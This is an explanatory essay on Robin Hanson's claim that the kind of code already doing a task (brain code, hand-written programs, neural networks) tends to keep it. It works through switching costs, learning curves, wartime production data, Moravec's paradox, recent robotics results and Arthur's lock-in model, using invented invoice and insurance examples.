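# Why the kind of code that already does a task tends to keep it: past investment, momentum and path dependence in human and artificial problem-solving

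## The claim: code that has been doing a task tends to keep it

A trained clerk, a hand-written program or a neural network can check an invoice. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, treats the stored structure that carries out such a task as code, whether it sits in a brain or in a computer. He claims that recent investment in having one kind of code do a task gives that kind an advantage in continuing to do it. This is a case of what economists call path dependence, in which later outcomes depend on earlier events as well as on present costs and merits. The idea bears on decisions about when to replace software and on how fast machines take over office work. Hanson came to it by asking how much of a future economy will run on human-like minds.

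Suppose a supplier bills a firm for 40 boxes of printer paper at $32 a box. Before the firm pays the $1,280, someone or something has to find the order, confirm the delivery, compare quantities and prices, check that the same bill did not arrive last month, and send odd cases to a person with the authority to settle them. For most of the history of business, a clerk did this. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) describe the accounting clerks of 40 years ago, who spent their days recording transactions, reconciling statements and compiling financial reports, and whose occupation seemed likely to become obsolete once computers arrived. What those clerks had learned about their work is brain code, in Hanson's sense of code, and so is the evolved machinery for reading, remembering and noticing that they used to learn it.

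A programmer can automate the same task by writing rules, such as holding payment whenever the billed quantity exceeds the delivered quantity. An engineer can instead train a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers that a training procedure adjusts using examples. Here the examples might be several years of invoices that clerks approved or refused.

A kind of code is a family of code that people, evolution or machines make in a similar way and that shares tools and habits. Hanson mostly works with two kinds, the code in brains and the artificial code that people write or train for computers. A comment on his blog, Overcoming Bias, apparently by Hanson himself, counts neural networks as the part of artificial code that comes from statistical analysis of large datasets, and describes that part as small but growing. It has since grown a great deal. Trained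 networks also differ from hand-written programs in how people make them and what tools they need, so for most purposes it is better to count them as a separate kind. The reasoning does not depend on there being exactly two kinds.

The kind of code that now does a task is the incumbent, and any kind that could replace it is a challenger. If clerks check a firm's invoices, brain code is the incumbent, and the rule-based program and the network are challengers. Once the firm installs the program, the program becomes the incumbent and brain code becomes a challenger.

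Investment is the money, time and effort that goes into getting code to do the task. For the clerk it is schooling, training and years of practice. For artificial code, Hanson's 2017 Overcoming Bias post *A Tangled Task Future* separates the fixed costs of writing the software and adapting neighbouring tasks to it from the running cost of the hardware. A firm that checks 50,000 invoices a year can spread those fixed costs over far more checks than a firm that checks 50, which is one reason machines took over the most frequent tasks early. Much of the investment ends up in small details. According to notes of a conversation with him published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2016), Hanson thinks complex systems typically improve through many small accumulated changes rather than a few central ones. In a ten-year-old invoice program, for example, one person might have added a line for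 a supplier who bills in two currencies, and another might have fixed the way it rounds tax.

### What Hanson claims, and how strongly

Hanson's *How Does Brain Code Differ?* makes the claim in only a few sentences. When people have recently invested in having one kind of code actually do a task, that investment tends to favour the same kind continuing to do it. Code also often connects to and coordinates with its own kind more easily than with other kinds, so a kind has an advantage at a task when it also does more of the tasks that the task must coordinate with. Hanson concludes from this that each kind of code has momentum, a tendency to carry on where it was, and that each kind clumps, so that neighbouring tasks tend to end up with the same kind of code.

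A firm that has run a rule-based invoice checker for a decade has an investment in the task, in the form of a list of exceptions, a set of test cases and two or three employees who know why the odd rules exist. The checker also has an advantage if the ordering system, the warehouse records and the payment system are conventional programs too, because it can exchange exact fields with them (order number, quantity, price), where a clerk would have to read a screen and retype.

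The working paper *Workflows and Automation* describes a similar effect in individual workers. Performing a task may raise a person's productivity at that task and at related ones. In the paper's model, automating the first few tasks in a closely related cluster adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of the automatable tasks to stay good at the rest. This is a theoretical result about human labour, not a test of Hanson's claim, but it gives one concrete way both of his effects could arise for brain code.

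Hanson's sentence about investment covers only recent investment in having the code "actually" do the task. A laboratory that has spent heavily on neural networks in general may well have made them better at checking a particular firm's invoices, but it has not invested in having them do that job. Hanson writes "lately" but doesn't say whether he means two years or twenty.

He is also modest about the size of the effect. He introduces his first batch of conclusions as weak tendencies that hold when all else is equal. The one about momentum is that brain code has "at least a small temporary advantage" on tasks that it has done lately and that must coordinate with many other tasks it does. He gives no data, no number for the advantage and no estimate of how long it lasts. The one empirical test he proposes in the post is for a different idea, that code written by other code becomes hard to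 change sooner than code written by people.

Still, "at least" allows for a larger advantage, and Hanson sometimes claims one. In *A Tangled Task Future*, he credits human brain software with two huge advantages, one of which is that many other systems have long been adapting to brains as the installed system. The two claims could both be true if a kind of code gets a small, short-lived edge on any single task from having done it recently, and a large one where thousands of connected tasks and institutions have grown up around it. The importance of the claim depends largely on the size of the advantage, but Hanson doesn't explain how a small one becomes huge.

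The adaptation of other systems deserves a place of its own among the sources of advantage. Hanson, in *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, says that the productivity of a category of software depends on past efforts to improve the software and also on past investment in other systems that match and complement it. Familiar artificial software gains from long work on fitting it to familiar hardware. Human software gains from its fit with language, firms, law and government. So an incumbent can draw an advantage from three sources:

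- past work on having this kind of code do this task;
- neighbouring tasks that the same kind of code already does;
- hardware, tools, laws and habits that people have adapted to this kind of code.

The last two overlap, since a neighbouring program is also part of the surroundings, but it helps to distinguish them. A firm could replace its clerks with software in every department, so that people do none of the neighbouring tasks, and still face an audit rule that requires a named person to sign for payments above $10,000.

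Hanson brought up these investments to answer an argument from his Twitter followers, whom he had asked what most software in the distant future would be like. Many expected human-like software to lose, and he was surprised that their main reason was that they expected whole new categories of software to appear, unlike both brains and the programs of the day. Only about a quarter expected human-like software to lose badly if it competed with familiar software alone. Hanson replied that a new category starts at a disadvantage because less has been invested in the category itself and in fitting other systems to it. This disadvantage could delay a new category or make it struggle at first, but it doesn't show that no new category will ever win, and Hanson doesn't claim that it does.

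The two posts come from different years. *Can Human-Like Software Win?* is listed among the 2017 titles in Overcoming Bias' *Sitemap* and quotes polls from 24 and 25 August 2017, so it dates from the end of that month or shortly after. *How Does Brain Code Differ?* is undated and missing from the *Sitemap*'s lists for 2017 and 2018. It also calls *The Age of Em* Hanson's first book, and George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson* page dates the publication of his second to January 2018. This evidence suggests the post was written in 2019 or later. Whatever the exact dates, Hanson made the claim when he could still describe trained networks as a few parts of artificial code.

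### Merit, priority and habit

Code can keep a task without any momentum, most obviously because it is better suited to the work. Hanson lists several such differences separately. A brain has to use all of itself to work through even a simple calculation step by step, so artificial code uses fewer resources on small, simple problems. Artificial code also does better where a task needs fast, precise communication across a range wider than one brain. Brain code is less modular (harder to split into parts that work alone), but in his view better integrated. These differences would matter even if nobody had ever invested in having either kind of code do the task.

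Some invented figures show how to separate design from history. Suppose the firm's hand-written program costs 30 cents per invoice, including the staff time that goes into correcting its mistakes, and a neural network would cost 40 cents today. Suppose also that the network would cost only 25 cents if it had received as many years of work on this task, and as much adaptation of everything around it, as the program has. Write $c_I$ for the incumbent's cost, $c_C$ for the challenger's cost today, and $c_C^*$ for the challenger's cost with equal past investment. The incumbent's lead is then

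$$c_C - c_I = (c_C - c_C^*) + (c_C^* - c_I)$$

or, in cents, $10 = 15 + (-5)$. Past investment gives the program a 15-cent advantage, and design takes 5 cents of it back. The program keeps the task although it is the worse design for it. With a $c_C^*$ of 38 cents, the same 10-cent lead would consist of 2 cents of history and 8 cents of merit.

An accountant can measure the other two costs, at least after a trial, but $c_C^*$ is the cost of a network with a decade of work behind it, and that cost is a guess until someone does the work. This makes momentum hard to measure, and people who disagree about a challenger's potential can attribute the same 10-cent gap to different causes.

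Brains add a further complication. Hanson stresses that evolution put an enormous effort into human brain code. The quality of that code today is a product of that effort, so merit is in a sense old investment. The word "lately" helps separate merit from momentum, though the line between them isn't sharp. What evolution built over millions of years counts as part of what brains are good at, while the momentum claim is about recent investment, such as the past few decades of training clerks, designing forms and writing accounting manuals.

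Being first to do a task is also different from having momentum, though people easily confuse the two. Before there were artificial computers, brains did every mental task, including long division and copying ledgers. If being first were enough to keep a task, clerks would still be adding up columns by hand. Hanson also observes that most code in use today is not an edited version of the first code that did each task. Artificial code tends to rot, becoming harder to change usefully as people repeatedly adapt it, so people keep rewriting similar systems from scratch.

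That observation is consistent with momentum in Hanson's sense, which is a property of kinds of code. A rewrite usually replaces one piece of code with another of the same kind. When a firm throws out its 1998 invoice program, the programmers who write the new one bring the same languages, the same testing methods and probably the old list of exceptions, so hand-written software still does the task. A kind of code can keep a task even when individual programs, or individual clerks, are replaced often.

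Habit also differs from momentum. A firm may keep its clerks because no manager has reconsidered the choice in years. Hanson has in mind a system designer who does reconsider it and asks which kind of code is more cost-effective in each application. If momentum is real, that designer will still find that the existing code has an advantage. An outside consultant with no attachment to the old system could quickly overcome a firm's habit, but would still have to price the missing exceptions, the retraining and the audit rule. In actual firms the two mix, so an observer can't tell which one is at work just from seeing that an old system is still in use.

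### Emulations, and why Hanson asks

Hanson's interest in this comes from his work on emulations. An emulation, or em, is a hypothetical working copy of a particular human brain running on a computer. Engineers would scan a brain in fine detail, build a model of its cells and their connections, and run the model so that it responds to signals as the original brain would. Hanson told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that the builders would need to know how each type of cell processes signals, but not why the arrangement works at higher levels, so they would be copying code that they could not have written. Nobody has built a human em, and some readers of *The Age of Em* doubt that the world it describes will ever come about. Farrell (2016), in *The Age of Em Won’t Happen*, enjoyed the book but sided with the economist Tyler Cowen against its forecast.

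Ems matter to the argument because they would let brain code run on the same machines as artificial code. Brain code now runs only in brains, while artificial code runs on hardware that improves much faster. If that continues, Hanson accepts that artificial systems will eventually do everything better and more cheaply, and past investment could only delay this. Once ems remove the hardware advantage, designers have to choose between kinds of code based on their quality and what past investment has done for each. He thinks that in a competitive economy these choices may be the main factor in how many resources go to running human-like minds, and he gives those minds a fair chance of a long future.

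The momentum claim applies even without ems, for example to a firm choosing between a rule-based program and a neural network this year. It can also count against Hanson's hopes for brain code. A commenter on Overcoming Bias granted that the brain has a head start but objected that copying brains is far off while machines that displace workers are near, so engineered systems will fill most niches in the economy before the first em arrives. By Hanson's reasoning, that order matters. If a neural network has checked a firm's invoices for thirty years by the time an em accountant becomes affordable, the firm's ordering system, audit rules and staff habits will have come to fit the network. Brain code would then benefit from recent investment only in the tasks that people had kept doing themselves.

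## What past investment buys, and when staying with the old code is rational

A network that has checked a firm's invoices for thirty years has advantages over a newly built one that have little to do with its design. Each advantage took money or time to acquire, and a firm that wants to replace the network has to spend that money or time again, copy what it can, or do without.

One of these advantages is that people have already noticed many of the old system's mistakes and removed their causes. Common mistakes turn up within weeks, but rare ones take much longer. Suppose one invoice in 10,000 comes from a supplier that merged with another company after the firm placed its order. A system that has handled 50,000 invoices has probably processed about five of these, and the chance that it has processed none is below 1%. If the firm tries out a challenger on 1,000 invoices, there is a 90% chance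 that none of them will be of this kind. The trial would look fine, and the firm would find the gap afterwards, with real payments at stake. A better design doesn't help much here, because the designer would still need to know that such mergers happen and how this firm treats them. Testing the challenger on old cases does help, if the firm has kept records of them.

People also invest effort in learning to use a system. In a survey of path dependence, Douglas Puffert retells the economist Paul David's account of the QWERTY keyboard, in which office managers bought QWERTY typewriters partly because they could hire typists who had trained on them. The makers of those typewriters benefited from the effort that typists and typing schools had put into training.

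The typists' training is an example of complementary investment, which is investment that makes other things fit one kind of code. Brain code has plenty of it. A manager can tell a clerk in one sentence to hold everything from a certain supplier until Friday, because ordinary language developed among brains. Job titles, supervision and the working day are all set up for employees who have brains, and contract law is set up for parties who can make a promise and be held to it. Conventional programs also have complements, such as chips that carry out instructions one after another at great speed, and file formats that put the price and the quantity in fixed places.

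The investment that neural networks needed came from another industry. According to the essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, researchers had largely established the ideas behind deep learning (training networks with many layers) in the 1980s. Computer vision took off only around 2012 or 2013, because the method needed graphics chips, which chip makers had developed to draw images, and the idea of using them for AI came late. A firm choosing between vision programs in 1995 could not have bought the hardware that deep learning needed.

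### When switching pays

Suppose an insurer's current system costs $10 for each claim it processes, and a replacement would do the same work for $6. Both figures include the cost of mistakes. Building the replacement, testing it, connecting it to the insurer's other systems and training staff to use it would cost $100,000.

Write $v_{old}$ and $v_{new}$ for the two running costs per use, $F$ for the one-off switching cost and $N$ for the number of future uses that the owner expects. Switching pays when

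$$N(v_{old} - v_{new}) > F$$

The replacement saves $4 a claim, so the insurer needs more than 25,000 future claims to justify it. At 50,000 claims a year, the insurer recovers the cost in six months, but at 500 a year recovering it would take fifty years, so the insurer should keep the old code.

The number of future uses covers only the time until something else replaces the new system. An insurer with 10,000 claims a year would recover the cost of switching after two and a half years. If it expects a still better system in two years, it can count on only 20,000 claims and should skip this replacement. When new systems improve quickly, the old one can therefore stay in place for a while, because no single replacement would last long enough to recover the cost of switching to it.

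Liebowitz and Margolis give a slightly different form of this rule in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, where a firm will go on using an inferior technology as long as its average variable cost is below the average total cost of the new one. With 20,000 claims to come, the new system costs $11 per claim, made up of $6 to run it and $5 as a share of the $100,000. The old one still costs $10, so the firm keeps it. They class this as the mildest kind of path dependence, because nobody has made a mistake. Puffert finds it trivial and uninteresting, and points out that it lasts only as long as the old equipment does. Code has no service life in quite that sense, but clerks retire and computers wear out, and the old system then needs new spending too.

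The rule does not include what the insurer once spent on its old system. The threshold would be 25,000 claims whether that was $20,000 or $2 million. Past spending matters only through its present effects, such as a lower running cost. If three years of corrections cut the old system's cost from $14 a claim to $10, they also raised the threshold from 12,500 claims to 25,000.

The other effect is that the insurer has already paid to set up the old system but would have to pay to set up the new one. Suppose installing the old system from scratch would cost $90,000 today. A newly founded insurer would compare $90,000 plus $10 a claim with $100,000 plus $6 a claim, and should choose the new system if it expects more than 2,500 claims. The established insurer should switch only if it expects more than 25,000. If both expect 10,000, the newcomer should buy the new system and the established insurer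 should keep the old one, even though they face the same technology and prices.

Keeping a system because it has momentum differs from the sunk-cost fallacy, which is continuing with something because of past spending that can't be recovered. A manager commits the fallacy by arguing that the insurer can't drop a system after putting $2 million into it. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that the insurer had received the same system, in the same condition, as a gift. If it would still be worth keeping, the reasons lie in present and future costs, and the system has momentum. Otherwise, the insurer is keeping it because of the $2 million already spent.

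A manager who has learned to ignore sunk costs may make the opposite mistake and treat everything about the old system's past as sunk. The manager is right to disregard the $2 million but should still count the list of exceptions, because it saves money every day.

### The price of catching up

The rule so far treats the new system's running cost as fixed, although people usually get better at making and using things as they go along. The standard description is the learning curve, also called the experience curve or Wright's law, after Theodore Wright, who noticed the pattern in aircraft production in 1936. If the first use costs $c_1$, then the cost of use number $n$ is

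$$c(n) = c_1 n^{-b}$$

The exponent $b$ sets how fast the cost falls. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) defines the learning rate as the proportional fall in cost with each doubling of experience, which is $1 - 2^{-b}$. A 20% fall per doubling means $b$ is about 0.32. If the first use costs 100, the second costs 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth about 51. The thousandth use, after almost ten doublings, costs about 10.8.

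Suppose an incumbent has had those 1,000 uses when a challenger appears that takes half as much effort at equal experience. The challenger's first use takes 50 units of effort, nearly five times what the incumbent takes by then. After ten uses, the effort falls to about 24. The challenger needs about 116 uses to match the incumbent, and if it reaches 1,000 uses, it will take 5.4.

How long the catching up takes depends heavily on the learning rate:

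| Fall in cost per doubling | Exponent $b$ | Incumbent's cost after 1,000 uses | Uses a twice-as-good challenger needs to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 35.0 | about 10 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 10.8 | about 116 |
| 30% | 0.51 | 2.9 | about 260 |

When a code improves little with use, a long record does little to protect it from being replaced. It also matters how much better the challenger is. At the 20% rate, a challenger that takes only a fifth less effort than the old code at equal experience needs 500 uses to catch up.

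In the 20% case, the first 116 uses of the challenger cost about 555 more in total than the same uses of the incumbent would have, about as much as 51 uses of the incumbent. This extra cost belongs in the switching rule's switching cost. Later savings make up for it by about the challenger's 375th use if the incumbent's cost per use would have stayed at 10.8, and by about the 460th if it would have kept falling.

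A firm that expects thousands of uses can sensibly pay this cost itself, provided that it keeps the benefit. If every firm can learn from the early uses, each would rather be user number 117, and the challenger may never get its first 116 uses while the incumbent keeps gaining more. Puffert describes an argument by Liebowitz and Margolis that the owner of a better technique could get around this by pricing it below cost at first to attract early adopters, then making the money back later. Governments sometimes pay too, as early buyers or through subsidies. Occasionally buyers with different needs pay, as people who wanted better graphics did for the chips that neural networks later ran on.

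### What wartime factories show about learning

Learning curves fit many products well, but a good fit doesn't prove that experience makes things cheaper. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used cost and production data for 62 technologies, over periods of 10 to 39 years, to test how well several formulas would have predicted later costs from earlier ones. Wright's law did best, but a plain time trend, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year regardless of production, did almost as well. This is because production tended to grow exponentially, so experience and time increased together. Lower costs can also raise production, since a product that gets cheaper for some other reason will sell more.

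This difference matters for momentum because, if use lowers costs, the incumbent gets the benefit and the challenger has to catch up. If costs fall because knowledge in general improves, a challenger may get much of the benefit without first being used.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used American military production during the Second World War to separate the effect of experience from that of time. The armed forces ordered what they needed largely regardless of price, and production rose sharply and then fell, so output didn't simply increase with time. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had cut output sharply by the following spring. Labour hours per car kept falling more or less throughout, which suggests that accumulated experience mattered more than the current rate of production.

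Their data consist of 152 monthly series on labour productivity for aircraft, ships and vehicles, early and late unit costs for 523 military products, and 10 indices of contract prices. They fitted a formula in which cost depends on both cumulative production $Z$ and time $t$:

$$c_t = c_0 Z_t^{-b} e^{-at}$$

Here $b$ measures learning from experience with a particular product, and $a$ measures improvement common to all products. The two accounted for roughly equal parts of the average fall in cost, and the journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reports the same result. Individual products varied widely around that average.

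In the invented example, the incumbent's cost fell from 100 to 10.8. If experience and the general trend contributed equally to that fall in proportional terms, each cut the cost by a factor of about three. A challenger that arrives now would get the general improvement without any experience of its own. Its first use would cost about 16, compared with 50 under the pure learning curve, and it would match the incumbent after 13 or 14 uses instead of 116. A long learning curve can therefore exaggerate the incumbent's lead, though this calculation assumes that the challenger can use the general improvements as well as the incumbent can, which won't always be true.

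Lafond and colleagues leave open what experience consists of. It could be practice, or the research or new machinery that tend to accompany production. They cite Thompson's work on the Liberty cargo ships, which found that much of the apparent learning came from extra capital. The economist Ethan Ilzetzki studied wartime aircraft plants and found that higher demand raised productivity much more in plants that were already short of capacity than in plants with room to spare. The plants short of capacity improved their methods, outsourced work and reduced absenteeism because they had to.

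A clerk improves through practice alone, and Lafond and colleagues cite psychological experiments on tasks such as cigar rolling and reading inverted text in which performance follows a similar curve. Running a hand-written program doesn't improve it. Someone has to look at its failures and change it, and a firm under no pressure to do so may leave the same fault in place through thousands of invoices. A program's years in service are therefore a poor measure of how much its owner has invested in it.

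### Evolution as investment

According to Hanson, the investment in brain code is far older than the investment in any factory. He expects brain code to have an advantage on old and long-lasting problems, because it evolved to solve them. If so, machines should have the most trouble competing at the skills that have been evolving the longest.

Researchers noticed something like this pattern before Hanson wrote. It is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that computers did well at intelligence tests and checkers but lacked a one-year-old's abilities to perceive and move. In a passage reprinted in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he attributed this to "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world" in the sensory and motor parts of the brain. He guessed that abstract thought was less than 100,000 years old and seemed hard only because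 people were still bad at it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses the same argument to caution against judging AI models by visual puzzles that children can solve, because a five-year-old has a head start of 500 million years of evolution in processing images.

Evolution's investment in a skill depends on how strongly selection acted, as well as for how long. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) uses basic communication to show that age alone can't be the whole explanation, since it is old and yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds the condition that doing the task better must have made a large difference to survival and reproduction. Keen eyesight helps an animal whatever its neighbours can do, whereas skill at communicating helps little among others who are bad at it.

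Erdil also argues that the size of the genome limits what evolution could have invested in. He puts the brain at about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, so storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes. The human genome holds well under one gigabyte. That is too small for the detailed settings of an adult brain, so evolution must have worked on the brain's general design and its rules for learning. Each person has to learn the rest.

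### Does the pattern hold in 2026?

This pattern broadly holds, with some exceptions. Erdil predicted in December 2024 that AI would take over software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and research before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. A year later, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) noted that language models could solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level but could not write down the answers with a pencil.

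Running is one of the exceptions. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at a competition in Beijing, while Usain Bolt's world record is 9.58. No robot can yet reliably do the laundry from the basket to the ironing. Running is much older than folding clothes, so ranking skills by age alone would wrongly predict that running is harder for robots. Even if folding draws on old skills of the hand and eye, running is at least as old as those. The more obvious difference is that a running track is predictable, while a shirt changes shape whenever the robot touches it.

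Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, thinks the missing ingredient is data. People write a great deal about mathematics but almost nothing about how to move an arm while scrubbing a pan, because everyone already knows how and it is hard to put into words. A model that learns from text therefore picks up much more of what people know about mathematics than about scrubbing. The company tested its robots on everyday challenges proposed by an outsider, Benjie Holson, including using a key, turning a sock inside out and making a peanut butter sandwich. It took a model already trained on many other robot tasks and, for most challenges, added under nine hours of new data. The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average, while a comparison model without the earlier robot training didn't complete any of the tasks. That earlier training is an investment much like the ones above, and it meant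 that each further task took little new data to learn.

More data may not be enough, though. In *RoboQuest*, Liu, Majumder and colleagues (2026) had AI models control a simulated robot in a kitchen, with tasks that depended on hidden information, such as the label under a mug or the way a container opens. The best of six leading general models succeeded in 24% of episodes. When the researchers supplied the hidden information and tested the movements separately, the strongest models could perform most of them. In the full tasks, these models tended to fail because they stopped looking too soon. A smaller robot model trained on 366 hours of successful demonstrations almost never succeeded, perhaps partly because it keeps no memory of earlier steps.

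These results count against the version of the paradox in which movement is hard and thinking is easy. They are easier to reconcile with the idea that evolution is a form of investment, because animals have searched for hidden food for a very long time, and knowing when to keep looking is probably an old skill too. But this idea predicts very little if its defenders can call a task old or new after seeing how well machines did on it.

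*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* raises a related objection. Nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks, and AI researchers mostly discuss the ones they find interesting. They don't discuss measuring the brightness of an image, which is easy for both people and computers, or predicting stock prices, which is hard for both. The tasks they do discuss are hard for one and easy for the other, so these will show the paradox whether or not it holds in general. Erdil does offer a measure that a fairer test could use. Heavy selection should leave people with similar abilities, so a large gap between typical and top performers suggests that evolution has done little to improve a skill and that machines should take it over early. Someone could measure that gap for a list of paid tasks drawn up in advance, then see which ones machines take over first.

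Vision, an old skill that selection must have favoured strongly, is the most telling case so far. Computers remained poor at it for decades after they had mastered arithmetic. Then object recognition improved dramatically within a few years, once researchers had suitable chips. So evolution's investment seems to explain why people see and move so well, and why machines took so long to compete. It is much less useful for predicting when a machine will catch up, which has depended more on hardware, data and how predictable the task is.

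The learning curve suggests one reason why such a long head start can end so abruptly. If each doubling of experience brings the same percentage gain, then the last 250 million of 500 million years of seeing count as a single doubling, worth 20% at the rate used above. Nobody knows evolution's learning rate, but if its returns diminished in a similar way, a challenger would not need 500 million years to come close, especially if many machines can pool what they learn. Robotics researchers have started to do this. The Conversation describes a project, Open X-Embodiment, that has gathered more than a million recorded movements from 22 types of robot. The pooling works only in part because robot skills, like clerks' skills, are fitted to particular surroundings, which for a robot include its own body. A movement that suits one robot's gripper, joints and balance may fail on another's.

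## How a small lead grows, and when it becomes permanent

Eyesight had done most of its evolving before any machine could compete with it. But an incumbent in business usually keeps receiving investment while challengers try to catch up, and much of that investment comes because the incumbent already does the task.

If a company sells a rule-based invoice checker to 200 firms for $5,000 a year each and spends a fifth of that $1 million on the program, it can buy $200,000 worth of programming a year. A rival that charges the same price and spends the same share, but has only 20 customers, can buy $20,000 worth. The bigger company also learns about more errors, because ten times as many invoices go through its program. Job-seekers learn the program that most employers have, and makers of accounting software connect their products to it first. All of this helps the company improve the next version.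 If buyers notice the difference, more of them choose the program, and the company starts the following year further ahead.

This loop can fail at any step. The owners may keep the revenue as profit, the error reports may go unread, or the new version may be better in ways that no buyer cares about. Suppose every step works, and 10% more use brings 10% more investment, which makes the program 3% better value, and each 1% of extra value attracts 2% more use. The original 10% then brings a further 6%, which brings another 3.6%, and so on until the total levels off at 25%, two and a half times the original lead. Each round adds 0.6 times as much as the one before, so the loop has a strength of 0.6. If buyers were twice as responsive, the strength would be 1.2. The 10% would bring 12%, then 14.4%, and the lead would keep growing until something else stopped it, such as a shortage of new customers.

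Economists knew about loops like this long before they could work out which firm would win. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*, Alfred Marshall wrote in 1890 that the market would go to whichever firm first got a good start, but this didn't determine which firm that would be.

### Arthur's model

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur addresses this gap by treating the growth of a market as a series of separate choices whose order nobody can foresee. He starts by observing that people learn from using a technology and build what they learn into better versions of it. Supersonic aircraft, for example, improved quickly once real ones were flying. He calls this increasing returns, meaning that each adoption makes the technology more attractive to the next adopter.

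In his model, a large number of firms own outdated equipment. Each keeps it until it breaks down, then has to pick technology A or technology B and stays with that choice for good. There are two types of firm in equal numbers. When neither technology has any users, R firms prefer A and S firms prefer B. If $n_A$ firms have already chosen A and $n_B$ have chosen B, the next firm's payoffs are:

| | Technology A | Technology B |
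|---|---|---|
| R firm | $a_R + r\,n_A$ | $b_R + r\,n_B$ |
| S firm | $a_S + s\,n_A$ | $b_S + s\,n_B$ |

Here $a_R$ is larger than $b_R$, and $b_S$ is larger than $a_S$. The numbers $r$ and $s$ are what each earlier adopter adds, so returns are increasing when both are positive. An observer knows all of this but not when each firm's equipment will break down, and to the observer the next firm to choose is equally likely to be an R or an S.

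Only A's lead, $d = n_A - n_B$, affects what the next firm does. An S firm gives up its own preference and takes A when

$$d > \frac{b_S - a_S}{s}$$

and an R firm takes B when $d$ falls below $-(a_R - b_R)/r$. Between these two limits each type follows its own taste, and the lead goes up or down by one at random. Past either limit, every firm chooses the leading technology, so the lead can only grow. Mathematicians call such limits absorbing barriers, because a process that reaches one never comes back.

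Suppose firms choose between rule-based invoice checkers and neural networks. R firms get tidy electronic invoices and prefer the rules by 3.5 units, while S firms get crumpled scans and prefer the network by 3.5. Each firm that adopts a method makes it worth 1 unit more to later firms. When the rules are ahead by three adopters, an S firm still does better with the network, by half a unit. When they are ahead by four, it does better with the rules, so every later firm chooses them and the market is locked in.

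From a tie, each technology wins half the time, and lock-in takes 16 choices on average. If $n_S$ is the lead at which A locks in (here 4) and $n_R$ the lead at which B does (here −4), then from a lead of $x$

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{x - n_R}{n_S - n_R}$$

With a lead of 2, A wins with probability 6/8. Even the first adopter of A raises A's chance of winning from 4/8 to 5/8. The JASSS page *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* prints the formula for these probabilities the wrong way round, giving B's chance as A's. Arthur's own formula for a start from a tie has the same error. The error is easy to check, because a larger lead for A must improve A's chances.

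The order in which firms choose can decide which kind of checker they end up with. Suppose there are four R firms and four S firms. If the R firms choose first, rule-based checkers gain a lead of 4 and all eight firms end up with them. If the S firms choose first, all eight end up with networks. If the two types alternate, four firms choose each kind, and either could still take over the market.

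In this model, merit improves a technology's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. If 60% of arriving firms are R firms, A wins about five times in six from a tie. If the first two arrivals happen to be S firms, A's chance drops to 58%. The strength of firms' preferences also matters. If R firms preferred A by only 1.5 units, B would lock in with a lead of 2, while A would still need a lead of 4. With R and S firms equally likely to arrive, A would then win only one time in three from a tie.

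A market locks in faster when each adopter adds more to a technology's value. In Puffert's version of the model, each firm prefers one technology by 2 units, and it takes ten adopters to add 1 unit. A technology therefore needs a lead of more than 20 adopters before firms that prefer the other one will choose it. The lead follows a random walk, which takes over 400 adoptions on average to get that far. When returns are this weak, both technologies may stay on the market long enough for something outside the model to change before either locks in.

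### What the model leaves out

Arthur deliberately kept the model simple. Firms can't wait for a technology to improve, and they know exactly what each one offers when they choose. Their payoffs don't depend on what later firms do, so they have no reason to predict it. Nobody owns either technology, so no owner can sell it below cost to win early customers.

He thought the main result would roughly hold even if most of these assumptions were relaxed. If every firm has its own preferences, firms give them up gradually as the lead grows, rather than all at a sharp threshold. Whether one option excludes the other then depends on how similar the firms' preferences are. If payoffs also depend on future adopters, expectations can make exclusion more likely, because firms will pick what they expect others to pick.

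The result depends on returns that keep increasing. With constant returns, $r$ and $s$ are zero, and R firms always take A while S firms always take B. A's lead still fluctuates, but it soon becomes small compared with the market. After 10,000 choices, a typical lead is about 100, which gives the leader 50.5%. With diminishing returns, each adopter makes a technology less attractive, as when power companies have dammed all the best sites and must use worse ones. The same would happen with the clerks who check invoices if their wages rose as more firms hired them. Firms then turn to whichever technology is behind, and the market again splits evenly.

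Returns can also increase for a while and then stop. If only a technology's first three adopters improve it, neither technology can gain more than 3 units from experience. That isn't enough to overcome a preference of 3.5, so both survive. This case matters for code because learning curves flatten with use. Two kinds of code that have both been used for a long time may share a task, each serving the firms it suits. If the learning had continued, an early lead of 4 would have driven one of them out.

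Lock-in also makes small subsidies ineffective. When A leads by 10, an S firm gains 6.5 units more from A than from B, so a subsidy of 5 units for B wouldn't change any firm's choice. After ten more firms have chosen A, the subsidy would have to exceed 16.5 units. In a tied market, 5 units would have persuaded even the R firms to choose B. Arthur warns that a government trying to keep two such technologies in balance has little room for error, because a small subsidy won't bring back the technology that has been shut out, and a large one will drive out the leader.

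### History that matters for a while, and history that matters for good

Arthur's model shows how a lead could become permanent, but an early lead can also matter for years without becoming permanent. Page (2005) separates the two cases in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*. A process has outcome dependence if what happens in one period depends on what happened before, and equilibrium dependence if the long-run pattern does. His example of outcome dependence alone comes from early Stuart England, where eligible men took turns in elected office. Whoever had just held a seat would not hold it next, so each outcome depended on earlier ones, but in the long run each man held the seat about equally often.

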